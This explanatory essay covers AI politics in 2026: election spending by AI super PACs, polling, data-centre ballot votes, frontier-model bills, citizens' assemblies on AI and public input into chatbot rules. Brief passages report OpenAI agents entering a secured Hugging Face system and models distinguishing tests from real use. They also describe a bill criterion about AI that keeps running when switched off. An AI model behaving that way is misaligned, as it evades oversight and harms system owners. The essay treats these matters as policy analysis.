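Culpepper's 2011 book argued that business gets its influence from lobbying skill and the deference of legislators, not from campaign donations. In 2026 people from the AI industry nevertheless donated to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on an election if they do not coordinate with the candidate. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favours light federal rules, while its rival, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter ones. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that it spend none of the money on elections.

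Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's law on frontier models, lost the race. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to support him.

The side that wanted regulation spent nearly twice as much as the industry side, which makes it unlikely that industry money decided the result. Voters choose between candidates of the same party for many reasons, so the defeat does not show that they rejected regulation either.

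The effects of the race are clearer than its causes. OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Sledge analysed federal spending records up to late October and found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Bores. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. This fits Culpepper's theory, since an industry that does best when the public isn't paying attention gains little by becoming an election issue.

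NDTV Profit gave these totals a few days after the vote on 3 November.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates who won | 10 | 41, with two races undecided |
| Win rate | 59% | 85% |

Leading the Future appears to have done much better, but many of its candidates ran in safe seats, which one party almost always wins. If a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 50 percent chance, about 43 of the 48, or 90 percent, should win even if the group's money changes nothing. A fair test would compare each candidate's result with those of similar candidates whom neither group supported.

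Spending on a candidate who is sure to win can still be useful to a donor who cares more about access to the new member than about who wins, but access does not guarantee agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails". Public First's winning candidates included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Both will enter Congress with experience of drafting such laws.

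Culpepper (2021) argues in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that business has lost influence partly because it is divided, and that governments can sometimes play companies off against one another. Because the donors disagree, a senator who wants to regulate frontier models can now cite Amodei's support.

### Did voters care about AI?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In an NBC News exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial (23 percent) or major (33 percent) factor in their choice for Congress (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). A week after the election, Brent Buchanan, who founded the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that in its poll AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

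For context on these two figures, Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) gives results from the AP Voter Poll, and Yeni Safak's *Over a third of Trump’s 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026) gives results from a voter survey by the pollster J.L. Partners.

| Survey | What voters said | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News | How much AI and data centres mattered to their vote | 23% crucial, 33% major |
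| AP Voter Poll | How much government corruption mattered to their vote | More than half crucial |
| Cygnal | What drove their vote | AI 1% |
| J.L. Partners | Which issue drove their vote | Cost of living or the economy 33%, no other issue above 9% |

The NBC and Cygnal results can both be right. NBC let people rate an issue as important without ranking it against others, while Buchanan's description suggests that Cygnal's respondents each chose one answer. If every voter considered the cost of living crucial and AI a major factor, NBC's method would record 100 percent for AI and Cygnal's zero. A single-choice question also makes nearly every issue look unimportant when one dominates, as the cost of living did in 2026. J.L. Partners found no other issue above 9 percent, although more than half of voters told the AP that corruption was crucial.

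NBC's figure has other weaknesses as a measure of concern about AI. The question combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about her electricity bill and a voter afraid of rogue models would have given the same answer. It also did not ask how the issue affected people's votes, so the 56 percent would include anyone influenced by it because they wanted more data centres. People do not always know why they voted as they did, and naming a subject in a question can make it seem more important than it was when they voted.

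In surveys that compare AI with other issues, respondents generally rank it well down the list. Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026), in *The Receipts*, surveyed 3,000 midterm voters and found that the cost of living motivated them most, and that healthcare, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also motivated them. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres, but voters were more concerned about the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

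An issue that only 1 percent of voters base their vote on is unlikely to decide an election unless the race is extremely close. If those voters went from an even split to nine to one, the gap between the candidates would change by 0.8 percentage points.

But voters have more than one concern, and politicians have to take that into account. Cygnal also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, and people placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Opponents can attack a candidate for defending an unpopular industry, even if few voters would have raised the subject themselves. NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, who expected members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of being on the wrong side of voters than of pro-AI spending.

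Culpepper argues that voters can influence a government only when it thinks they are paying attention. If so, what politicians believe about public attention to AI may matter as much as its actual level, and they clearly believed it had risen. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres, although a campaign group found that officials still issued some. His Democratic opponent attacked the change as a pause in name only, and he lost.

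J.L. Partners attributed about 70 percent of the Democrats' gains nationwide to turnout, particularly to Trump's earlier supporters staying home, so Abbott's defeat doesn't show that the issue of AI caused it. His change of policy before the vote is better evidence of public opinion's influence than his defeat.

### What a vote against a data centre means

On the same day, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres and similar developments, and the side opposed to construction won 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a plan for extra reviews.

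These results are much better evidence of whether people want a data centre nearby than of what they think about alignment. In August 2026, researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults and asked those who opposed a local data centre to explain why in their own words. The Conversation (2026) reports that 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of water or electricity. Only 13 percent expressed general distrust of AI or its industry. Some of those people may have been thinking about jobs or surveillance, so the share concerned about alignment was probably smaller.

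A data centre can also disturb nearby residents, for example with noise from its cooling systems, even if the models it runs are perfectly aligned. If a town rejects the project, the company may build in another state and train the same model there. A resident who fears that humans will lose control of AI might still vote for a data centre because the town needs the tax revenue and she knows her vote will not affect how the model behaves.

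The places that voted were not typical of the country. Ohio accounted for 21 of the 41 measures. Questions about data centres usually reach a local ballot because people there are already arguing about a data centre, so these towns probably had more opposition than most.

The votes may reflect opinions about AI as well as about data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that people who said AI does more harm than good also opposed data centres in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. In Cygnal's focus groups, participants called the buildings "soulless", and hearing that they support services such as Netflix persuaded few people. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the facilities. He is probably right, but that anxiety includes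 worries about jobs and children and distrust of billionaires, as well as concern about misaligned models. Politicians can respond to it by restricting construction without regulating the models.

On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill on federal construction permits that would also require regulators to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Senators had introduced the bill in September, so the election did not prompt its introduction. It still needed amendments and a final vote. Bills on the safety of frontier models had made less progress.

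### The bills on frontier models

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes three bills that deal with loss of control in different ways.

- *The FRONTIER Act* would make developers report incidents, assess the safety of their models continually and submit to independent audits. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in June 2026 and has 11 co-sponsors from both parties.
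- *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid the release of superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public.
- *The AI Kill Switch Act*, which the Democrat Ted Lieu plans to push, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown during certain catastrophic incidents.

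"Superintelligence" usually means AI that exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks, but the Sanders bill uses different criteria, which include being able to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to turn the system off. OpenAI's agents had already entered a secured system at Hugging Face in July. The ban could therefore cover models that companies already have if meeting some of the criteria is enough, or only distant future machines if a model has to meet them all.

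Congress cannot tell from polls which of these bills to choose, and a legislator who votes for audits and one who votes for a ban can both claim to be following public opinion. Most voters like the idea of an off switch, but that does not mean they want a cabinet secretary to control it, as Lieu proposes. Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative the pollster offers.

Any bill then has to get through the Senate, where a minority can prevent a vote unless 60 of the 100 members agree to hold one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 in the new Senate, so they would need four Republican senators even if every Democrat agreed.

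Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. If everyone votes, that is 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. AP reports that Trump has "bristled" at anything that could hold the industry back. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the need to survive a veto is an opportunity to pass a light-touch law that deals with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation, though those who want strict limits on frontier models would see such a law as a defeat.

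Preemption makes an agreement even harder. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not accepted the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Broader preemption might win Republican votes, but it would probably lose Democrats from states that have passed stricter laws. Wiener, who wrote several of California's, will be one of those Democrats.

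All this helps Leading the Future more than its win rate does, because a group that opposes a new law needs to block it at only one stage. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Such obstacles would slow a popular bill even if no company lobbied against it, and they partly explain Gilens and Page's finding that large majorities often fail to get the changes they want.

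Legislation is still possible despite these obstacles. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, and some Republicans have backed proposals to slow AI down. Nat Purser, who works for an organisation that wants audits of all frontier developers, told AP that she was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public had become more engaged and several states had passed laws. On 4 December, however, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas might reach a final bill, and lawmakers had not settled preemption.

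### Britain has fewer obstacles and still no bill

Britain's experience suggests that Washington's rules are not the whole explanation. Britain has no presidential veto or 60-vote requirement, and its House of Lords can delay most bills but not block them for good. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It then won a majority of more than 170 seats, but its government has not introduced a bill on frontier models.

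The British government had public support for regulating AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people for a March 2025 report, and 72 percent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent two years earlier. Under Wlezien's theory, policy should move somewhat after such a rise, at least if people noticed that the promised bill had not appeared. Few people probably did. People can support a law when a pollster mentions it without ever asking their member of parliament about its progress.

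Company influence may also have contributed without much open lobbying. Culpepper distinguishes lobbying from structural power, which companies have because governments depend on their investment. His examples include Ireland, where governments of different parties have all had to consider what American technology companies want. British ministers have courted AI investment as a source of growth, and news outlets reported in early 2025 that they had delayed the bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. Ministers in that position might delay a bill before any company complained.

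The British case counts most heavily against the idea that majority public support is enough to change policy, because Labour also had the votes in parliament. It is less useful for choosing between Culpepper's theory and that of Gilens and Page, because low salience and the government's need for investment would both lead to delay. A rise in salience would help to distinguish the two theories. If an AI incident became a leading issue in a British election and the government still did nothing, structural power would be the better explanation.

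## Can ordinary citizens make sound decisions about a technical risk?

American legislators learned from polls that most people want AI regulated, but not which bill to pass. A mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot to resemble the population, can give more detailed advice. Its members learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Citizens' assemblies, juries and panels all work in roughly this way. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,000 mini-publics worldwide.

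People make a sound decision when they get the relevant facts right, weigh the main alternatives and choose in line with their own values. Citizens can meet this standard without agreeing with experts. Trials on AI policy suggest that people are willing to put in the effort and that they learn from it. But the governments of Belgium and Taiwan, which ran the two largest trials described here, asked about AI's effects on society and about misinformation, not about how much risk of losing control of AI people should accept.

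### Objections to giving citizens a larger say

The most familiar objection is that citizens know too little. Most people cannot judge whether a test would catch a model that deceives its testers, and a few days of lessons will not change that. Panels are also slow. Belgium's ran from February to April 2024, not counting recruitment, and companies can release new models in that time.

Participation can also favour the most vocal people. Anyone can answer an open consultation, so many of the answers are likely to come from companies, campaigners and people with strong opinions and free time. Democracies also already have legislatures, whose members voters can dismiss, whereas voters cannot remove a panel chosen by lot.

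*Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich 2022) opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI, but none of its five objections is that citizens are ignorant. Himmelreich argues that broader participation is not needed for legitimacy, would duplicate existing institutions and would use up resources in ways that lead to injustice. A weekday meeting, for example, burdens a single parent on night shifts more than a retired lawyer. He also thinks that broader participation would create new moral problems and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the calls. He would instead make the agencies that carry out policy more democratic.

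The philosopher Cristina Lafont, cited in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026), argues that a mini-public requires everyone else to defer blindly to its members. If a panel of 60 people listens to experts for three weekends and comes to favour a ban that most voters oppose, the other voters have little reason to accept its conclusion because they have not heard what persuaded it. This is a strong argument against giving panels binding power, but a weaker one against panels that only advise, because the legislature and the public remain free to reject their advice.

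### Reasons to involve them anyway

Citizens sometimes know things that experts do not. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, radioactive rain fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Officials expected the contamination to pass within weeks, but the last restrictions did not end until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne later described how scientists had relied on measurements from clay soils, although the hills had peaty soils in which the caesium stayed available to plants. Scientists also ran an experiment on sheep in fenced plots. Farmers, who were not experts on radiation but knew the land and the animals, warned that hill sheep would do badly if penned in.

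Similarly, a nurse may know that staff on a busy ward approve whatever an AI system suggests. A rule requiring human approval would then protect patients less than its designers expect. *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* argues that local knowledge can make AI more effective and less harmful, but urges care about who takes part and in which decisions.

Participation may also make decisions more legitimate, particularly when companies would otherwise make them alone. Publix, a German centre for journalism, argues that companies present some decisions as purely technical when they also involve values, and that societal groups should contribute to those decisions.

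In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics by identifying eight arguments against democratising AI that they consider initially plausible but mistaken. Their position is closer to Himmelreich's than the papers' titles suggest, since he concludes that the question is less whether to democratise AI than how. His objections apply most strongly to involving the public in every design decision. An occasional panel on one important question takes far fewer resources, and it could advise the agencies he wants to make more democratic.

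### Can citizens choose the ends and experts the means?

In one popular compromise, citizens decide what AI policy should achieve and experts decide how to achieve it, so each group does what it seems best at. The philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended a version of this division for democracy in general. It lets people without technical training control the purposes of policy without having them vote on engineering decisions.

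Deciding how to meet a goal often involves value judgments too. Suppose citizens ask for AI agents that are "safe but useful", and engineers install a monitor that stops any action it classes as dangerous. Out of every 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous. On a strict setting, the monitor catches 95 percent of those but also stops 10 percent of the harmless ones. On a lenient setting, it catches 80 percent and stops 1 percent of the harmless ones. The strict setting catches 15 more dangerous actions and interrupts 8,991 more harmless ones, or about 600 interruptions for each extra catch. Engineers can calculate that ratio, but they cannot tell from the request for "safe but useful" agents whether the extra catches are worth the interruptions.

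People also revise their goals when they learn what they would have to give up to achieve them. Someone who wants "no risk" may accept a little once she hears that avoiding it entirely would mean doing without a medical tool. If she never hears about that tradeoff, she will state a goal that she might not hold for long.

Belgium's panel came close to adopting this division. In *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), Belgium's EU presidency reports that the organisers deliberately left out descriptions of how AI works because they considered the citizens' expertise "social and human, not technological". They also asked for a vision of AI's development rather than recommendations on what the EU should do. One message from the panel was that AI should help people without replacing them. That is a reasonable goal, but a minister could cite it to support either a tax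 on automation or a subsidy for training.

A better arrangement would have experts and citizens take turns. Experts would set out a few workable options and their likely consequences, citizens would choose among them or ask for others, and experts would report back if the choice did not work. In the monitor example, citizens would see both settings and the 600 interruptions without needing to understand the software.

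### A mini-public step by step

A government considering whether to make developers pass an outside audit before releasing a frontier model could consult a mini-public in seven steps.

1. *Question*: officials ask something that involves a real choice, such as whether a release should wait for an audit even if this delays useful products by three months.
2. *Selection*: organisers invite thousands of people at random and choose a panel from those who accept.
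3. *Briefing*: members receive an introduction that supporters and opponents of audits have both checked.
4. *Experts*: members question people who disagree, such as an auditor, a developer and a critic who thinks audits give false reassurance.
5. *Discussion*: members talk in small groups, and a facilitator makes sure that confident speakers do not dominate.
6. *Recommendations*: members draft proposals, vote on them and record objections.
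7. *Reply*: the government answers each recommendation by a fixed date and gives reasons for those it rejects.

Organisers can steer the result at any of these steps, even without meaning to. Petit and Oleart observed the Belgian panel and the European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds. At the Commission's panel, members' first questions went to experts only on the last day of the first session, and an improvised theatre group gave comic answers alongside the real ones. In the final working session, one member was still asking what "metaverse" meant. The organisers also showed a promotional video by the carmaker Renault without a critical view to balance it.

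Participants have less control over the official reply than over any other step. France's citizens' convention on climate met in 2019 and 2020, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on its proposals unfiltered. His government later dropped some and weakened others.

### Why selection by lot needs quotas

A purely random draw is fair in the sense that everybody has the same chance of a seat, but a small panel can still look unlike the country. If a minority makes up 5 percent of the population, each randomly chosen person has a 95 percent chance of not belonging to it. The chance that nobody on a panel of 50 belongs to it is

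0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077,

or 7.7 percent. In a country with ten separate minorities of this size, a random panel of 50 would miss at least one of them more than half the time.

Organisers therefore stratify the selection by setting quotas for characteristics such as age and region and drawing members by lot within them. Even with quotas, very small panels can leave out minorities. A random panel of 12, the size of the British one, would miss a 5 percent minority 54 percent of the time, and a proportional quota would give that minority only 0.6 of a seat.

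Belgium's organisers invited 16,200 people, sending half the invitations to people in less favourable circumstances, who tend to be less willing to join. About 7 percent, or 1,170 people, enrolled. The organisers selected 60 of them by language, region, age, sex, social and economic situation, origin and right to vote in European elections. They paid each member 320 euros, arranged childcare, and offered hotel rooms to people who lived far away. Only three of the 60 dropped out.

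Despite these efforts, 47 percent of the panel had higher education, compared with a target of 41 percent. Members also rated their interest in AI at 4.2 out of 5 before they began. Quotas for age and region cannot correct for this, because people who hate AI or find it boring may ignore the invitation whatever their age. Organisers can also set quotas for opinions, as Climate Assembly UK did for concern about climate change.

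### Four panels on AI

*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) describes the British panel, which met alongside the summit at Bletchley Park. *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* (Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs) describes the largest of the four, and *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes the most recent.

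| Panel | Organiser | Members | Time together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | A non-profit group | 12 | Two hours online, four days in London | Recommendations, the first for a global governing body |
| Belgium, 2024 | Foreign ministry | 60 | Three weekends | Nine key messages |
| Taiwan, 2024 | Digital ministry | 447 | One afternoon, online | Survey answers and a summary of opinions |
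| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Two universities | 40 | Meetings in November | 20 proposals |

The British and Swiss organisers had no power to carry out their panels' proposals. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* lists what followed in Britain, and the list includes no government reply. Members spoke at a technology industry conference in December 2023, and three of them joined a session with more than 40 representatives of 11 businesses. The UN's scientific panel and yearly dialogue fall well short of the global governing body that the British members wanted.

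Belgium held its panel while it chaired the Council of the European Union. The panel was meant to influence the EU's priorities for the next five years. It could not affect the EU's AI Act, because negotiators had agreed on the law in December 2023, two months before the panel's first weekend. According to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), the organisers presented the results to politicians and companies on 25 May. Members had written that they had done their part and now expected decision makers to do theirs.

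Petit and Oleart call the Belgian and Commission panels "citizenwashing", meaning that officials used citizens to make existing policy look democratic. Some of what they saw in Belgium supports the charge. The organisers gave no initial briefing but shared a list of books and films, including books by Microsoft executives. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business, and Petit and Oleart saw no trade unions or critics from digital rights groups among them. Because members had been so critical of AI in the early sessions, the organisers changed the speakers for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion.

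Yet the members did not simply endorse existing policy. They warned that AI monopolies could endanger democracy and suggested that a tax on robots might pay for training. Press Club Brussels published the organisers' conclusion that EU policy did not sufficiently address the panel's concerns about deepfakes and the environment. There is stronger evidence that the panel was steered than that the steering determined the result.

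Taiwan's assembly had the clearest connection to government action. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of less than 1 percent. The 447 people who attended on 23 March met in 44 small groups, 32 of ordinary citizens and 12 of people in digital jobs. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists the four questions they discussed, including whether to strengthen companies' self-regulation or government supervision. Many participants wanted both. Some proposed heavy fines, and others wanted to suspend AI systems that had spread false information until someone had reviewed and improved them.

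Less than a month later, the ministry discussed the results with large international technology companies, which responded positively to the idea of submitting their language models to a government testing centre. The companies also presented ways to label AI-generated content, some of which they already used. The ministry linked the assembly to a draft anti-fraud law that would require advertising platforms to disclose deepfakes. Taiwan's legislature passed the law in July 2024.

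The assembly's contribution to the law is less clear. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, later said the government had convened the assembly to deal with fraudulent advertisements made with AI. But the four official questions were about information integrity in general, and the cabinet had already proposed the draft law by the time the ministry wrote up the results. The assembly may have given the government confidence that the public would support the law, which would be useful even if the idea came from officials.

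Companies have also consulted the public about their own models. Democracy Technologies judged that the early consultations, run by Anthropic and OpenAI with a non-profit partner, did not meet the usual standards for citizens' assemblies.

### Did the participants learn, or only change their minds?

The better evidence of learning comes from Taiwan. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, reports that the 436 people surveyed before and after the discussion answered knowledge questions more accurately afterwards and found the subject more complex than they had expected. Their views on policy changed less. Support for making platforms detect AI-generated content rose by 2.6 percentage points to 89 percent, a net change of about 11 people. Nearly everyone already held this view, so an afternoon's discussion was unlikely to change it much.

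Opinions changed much more in Belgium. The organisers asked members to rate their agreement with various statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement).

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Citizens chosen by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

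The organisers attribute such changes to the transforming effect of citizens' panels. But they measured attitudes, not knowledge, and mention no control group. The members had tried 15 AI applications on the first day and heard mostly favourable speakers, so they may have become more trusting either for good reasons or because few people had argued the other side. A similar doubt applies to the Harvard audience whose estimates of extinction risk rose after a talk. To separate learning from persuasion, organisers could test factual knowledge and give two panels the same question but different sets of speakers. If both panels reached similar conclusions, the choice of speakers would matter less than critics fear.

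Not all the members thought they had learned enough, and recognising such limits is part of making a sound decision. One agreed with the content of the proposal to keep humans "in the loop" but abstained from the vote because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate. Another thought the panel knew too little to treat the economic system as a separate subject.

### The Habermas Machine

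Small panels leave out nearly everyone, and large ones need many trained facilitators. AI might help with both problems. In October 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published an experiment in *Science* with the Habermas Machine, a system designed to find a statement that a divided group can accept. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate.

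Members of a small group write down their own opinions on a question. A language model uses these to write several candidate group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and the system combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, the language model uses their criticism to write revised versions, and the members choose between them.

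More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments on divisive political questions such as immigration and climate change. The researchers compared the system's statements with those of human mediators working from the same opinions. Participants preferred the system's statements 56 percent of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after the process. The revised statements included dissenters' points while respecting the majority's position. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly, whose members they chose to resemble the British population.

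The 56 percent preference for the Habermas Machine over human mediators is a modest advantage, and the mediators were participants given the role, not professionals. Group members exchanged written opinions through the system and did not talk to each other. The system also does not check facts, so a group could converge on a clear, popular statement that is false, which is a serious limitation for a panel on technical risk.

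The system also optimizes a stand-in for its real goal, as the boat in CoastRunners did when it went round in circles. It selects statements for predicted approval, which is not the same as agreement. Nearly everyone could approve of "AI should be safe without holding back innovation", including people who want a ban and people who want no new laws. If members of a panel on AI approved that sentence, they would have agreed on wording but left the policy decision to somebody else.

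### What AI could add to deliberation, and what it could remove

Assessments in 2026 judged AI useful for some parts of deliberation and harmful for others. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Weinberg (2026) sees potential for tens of thousands of people to take part in structured discussions. AI could translate, explain policy documents in plain language and sort comments by theme. But Weinberg warns that automatic summaries tend to understate disagreement and lose uncommon views. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan are about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary may put them under a general heading or leave them out.

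That warning seems to conflict with the finding that the Habermas Machine took account of dissenters. A difference in procedure probably explains this. The Habermas Machine worked with a handful of people at a time, and all of them saw the draft and could object to it. Someone whose comment is one of 10,000 may never find out how the software classified it.

Weinberg recommends that participants be able to see how a system has categorised their contributions and report mistakes, and that independent testers confirm that a summarising tool preserves minority views about as well as a person would before public bodies use it. No international standard for such tools exists, and public bodies often lack staff who could evaluate what private suppliers sell them. Weinberg considers these larger obstacles than the technology.

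Chwalisz and colleagues, most of whom work with DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, have a different concern. They argue that assemblies are valuable partly because members practise skills such as reasoning, listening and sharing responsibility for a decision. They name seven of these "deliberative muscles", which weaken without use. Live translation strengthens people's ability to hold a dialogue by letting them argue with someone they otherwise could not. If a chatbot writes a member's contribution for her, she does not practise these skills. They classify as harmful systems that generate a consensus without people meeting, which would cover the basic design of the Habermas Machine.

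This account is helpful for choosing tools, but its central claim, that decisions are more rigorous and legitimate when the process exercises people's skills, is a hypothesis not yet proven. One could test it by giving similar panels the same question with and without AI summaries, then comparing their recommendations and how well they can explain them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports the technology but is similarly cautious about the evidence. It argues that some of the components have succeeded where people planned the process with care, but that their reliability in everyday use remains unproven.

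### When AI shapes the discussion about AI

A facilitator who favours a particular view influences only the discussion at her own table. If a single AI system had summarised all 44 groups' discussions in Taiwan, a slight tendency to soften criticism would have skewed all 44 summaries in the same direction. Comparing the summaries would not reveal the error, because the shared bias would look like consensus among the groups.

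AI companies also have an interest in the outcome of citizens' panels on AI. Belgium's panel cited OpenAI as an example of how a few companies hold too much power over the technology. The organisers tested an OpenAI model, supplied through Microsoft, for summarising some of the panel's discussions, and a Microsoft employee sat on the committee that oversaw the panel. This does not appear to have distorted the panel's conclusions, since the citizens approved the final text themselves and the summaries were only an experiment. But if a government used such summaries as its main record, it would depend on a company's product to learn what citizens thought of that company.

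The Belgian test illustrates how hard it is to judge quality. The organisers compared the summaries with the facilitators' notes and found them largely consistent, with a few details missing. Some laptop recordings were too poor to transcribe. The organisers still called the technology "highly effective", while Petit and Oleart described the transcription test as unsuccessful. Neither assessment shows whether the missing details were trivial or were a minority's objections.

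A distortion can be unintentional. A company trains its model towards answers that people prefer, and people may prefer a calm summary to an angry one. Choosing a model from another company would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but developers use similar methods and data, so their models could share this tendency. Independent tests would help, but frontier models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use, which makes testing harder.

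*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* endorses a proposal by Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali to keep language models away from formal democratic decisions and use them to support informal public discussion. A citizens' panel falls between the two, because its advice is not binding but may influence a law. For a panel on AI, it would be safest to let software translate and transcribe, and have people choose the speakers, lead the discussion and write the recommendations. The panel should also keep the original recordings, so that anyone who doubts a summary can check it against what the members said.

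## How have AI companies let the public shape the behaviour of their models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked about a thousand people or more how chatbots should behave, and some of the answers have influenced models in public use. In each case the company set the questions and decided what to do with the answers. The best documented exercise is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to steer technology. They published their data and explained most of their choices, so outsiders can follow the steps from the public vote on rules to the trained model.

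### Recruiting people and collecting rules

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) used a survey company to recruit 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not let the researchers match the sample by race.

To take part, people had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had produced confused and off-topic contributions. The researchers assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT would fail both questions, so the sample was more representative of Americans who follow AI than of the whole public, which includes people who ignore AI but are still affected by it.

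Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before writing one, which reduced repetition and nonsense. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

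The Collective Intelligence Project then cut the statements to 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, and reworded some statements so that it could keep them. One of the statements it removed was "The AI should report illegal activity". The staff had a practical reason, because a chatbot in 2023 had no means of reporting anybody. But an AI agent with access to e-mail could report its user to the police, and many people would want a say in whether it should.

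### How Polis finds agreement across groups

A simple count of votes would let a large group impose its preferences on a small one. Polis guards against this by sorting participants into opinion groups according to how they voted, without asking about their politics or background. In this case it found two groups. For each statement, it estimates the chance that a member of each group would agree and multiplies the estimates together:

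score = product over all groups of (agreeing votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep a statement with few votes from getting an extreme score. If only one person in a group has voted, and that person agreed, the estimate for the group is 2/3 rather than 100 percent.

Suppose one group has 300 members and the other has 100, and everybody votes on two statements.

| | Support in the group of 300 | Support in the group of 100 | Overall support | Score |
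|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 10% | 70% | 0.10 |
| Statement B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

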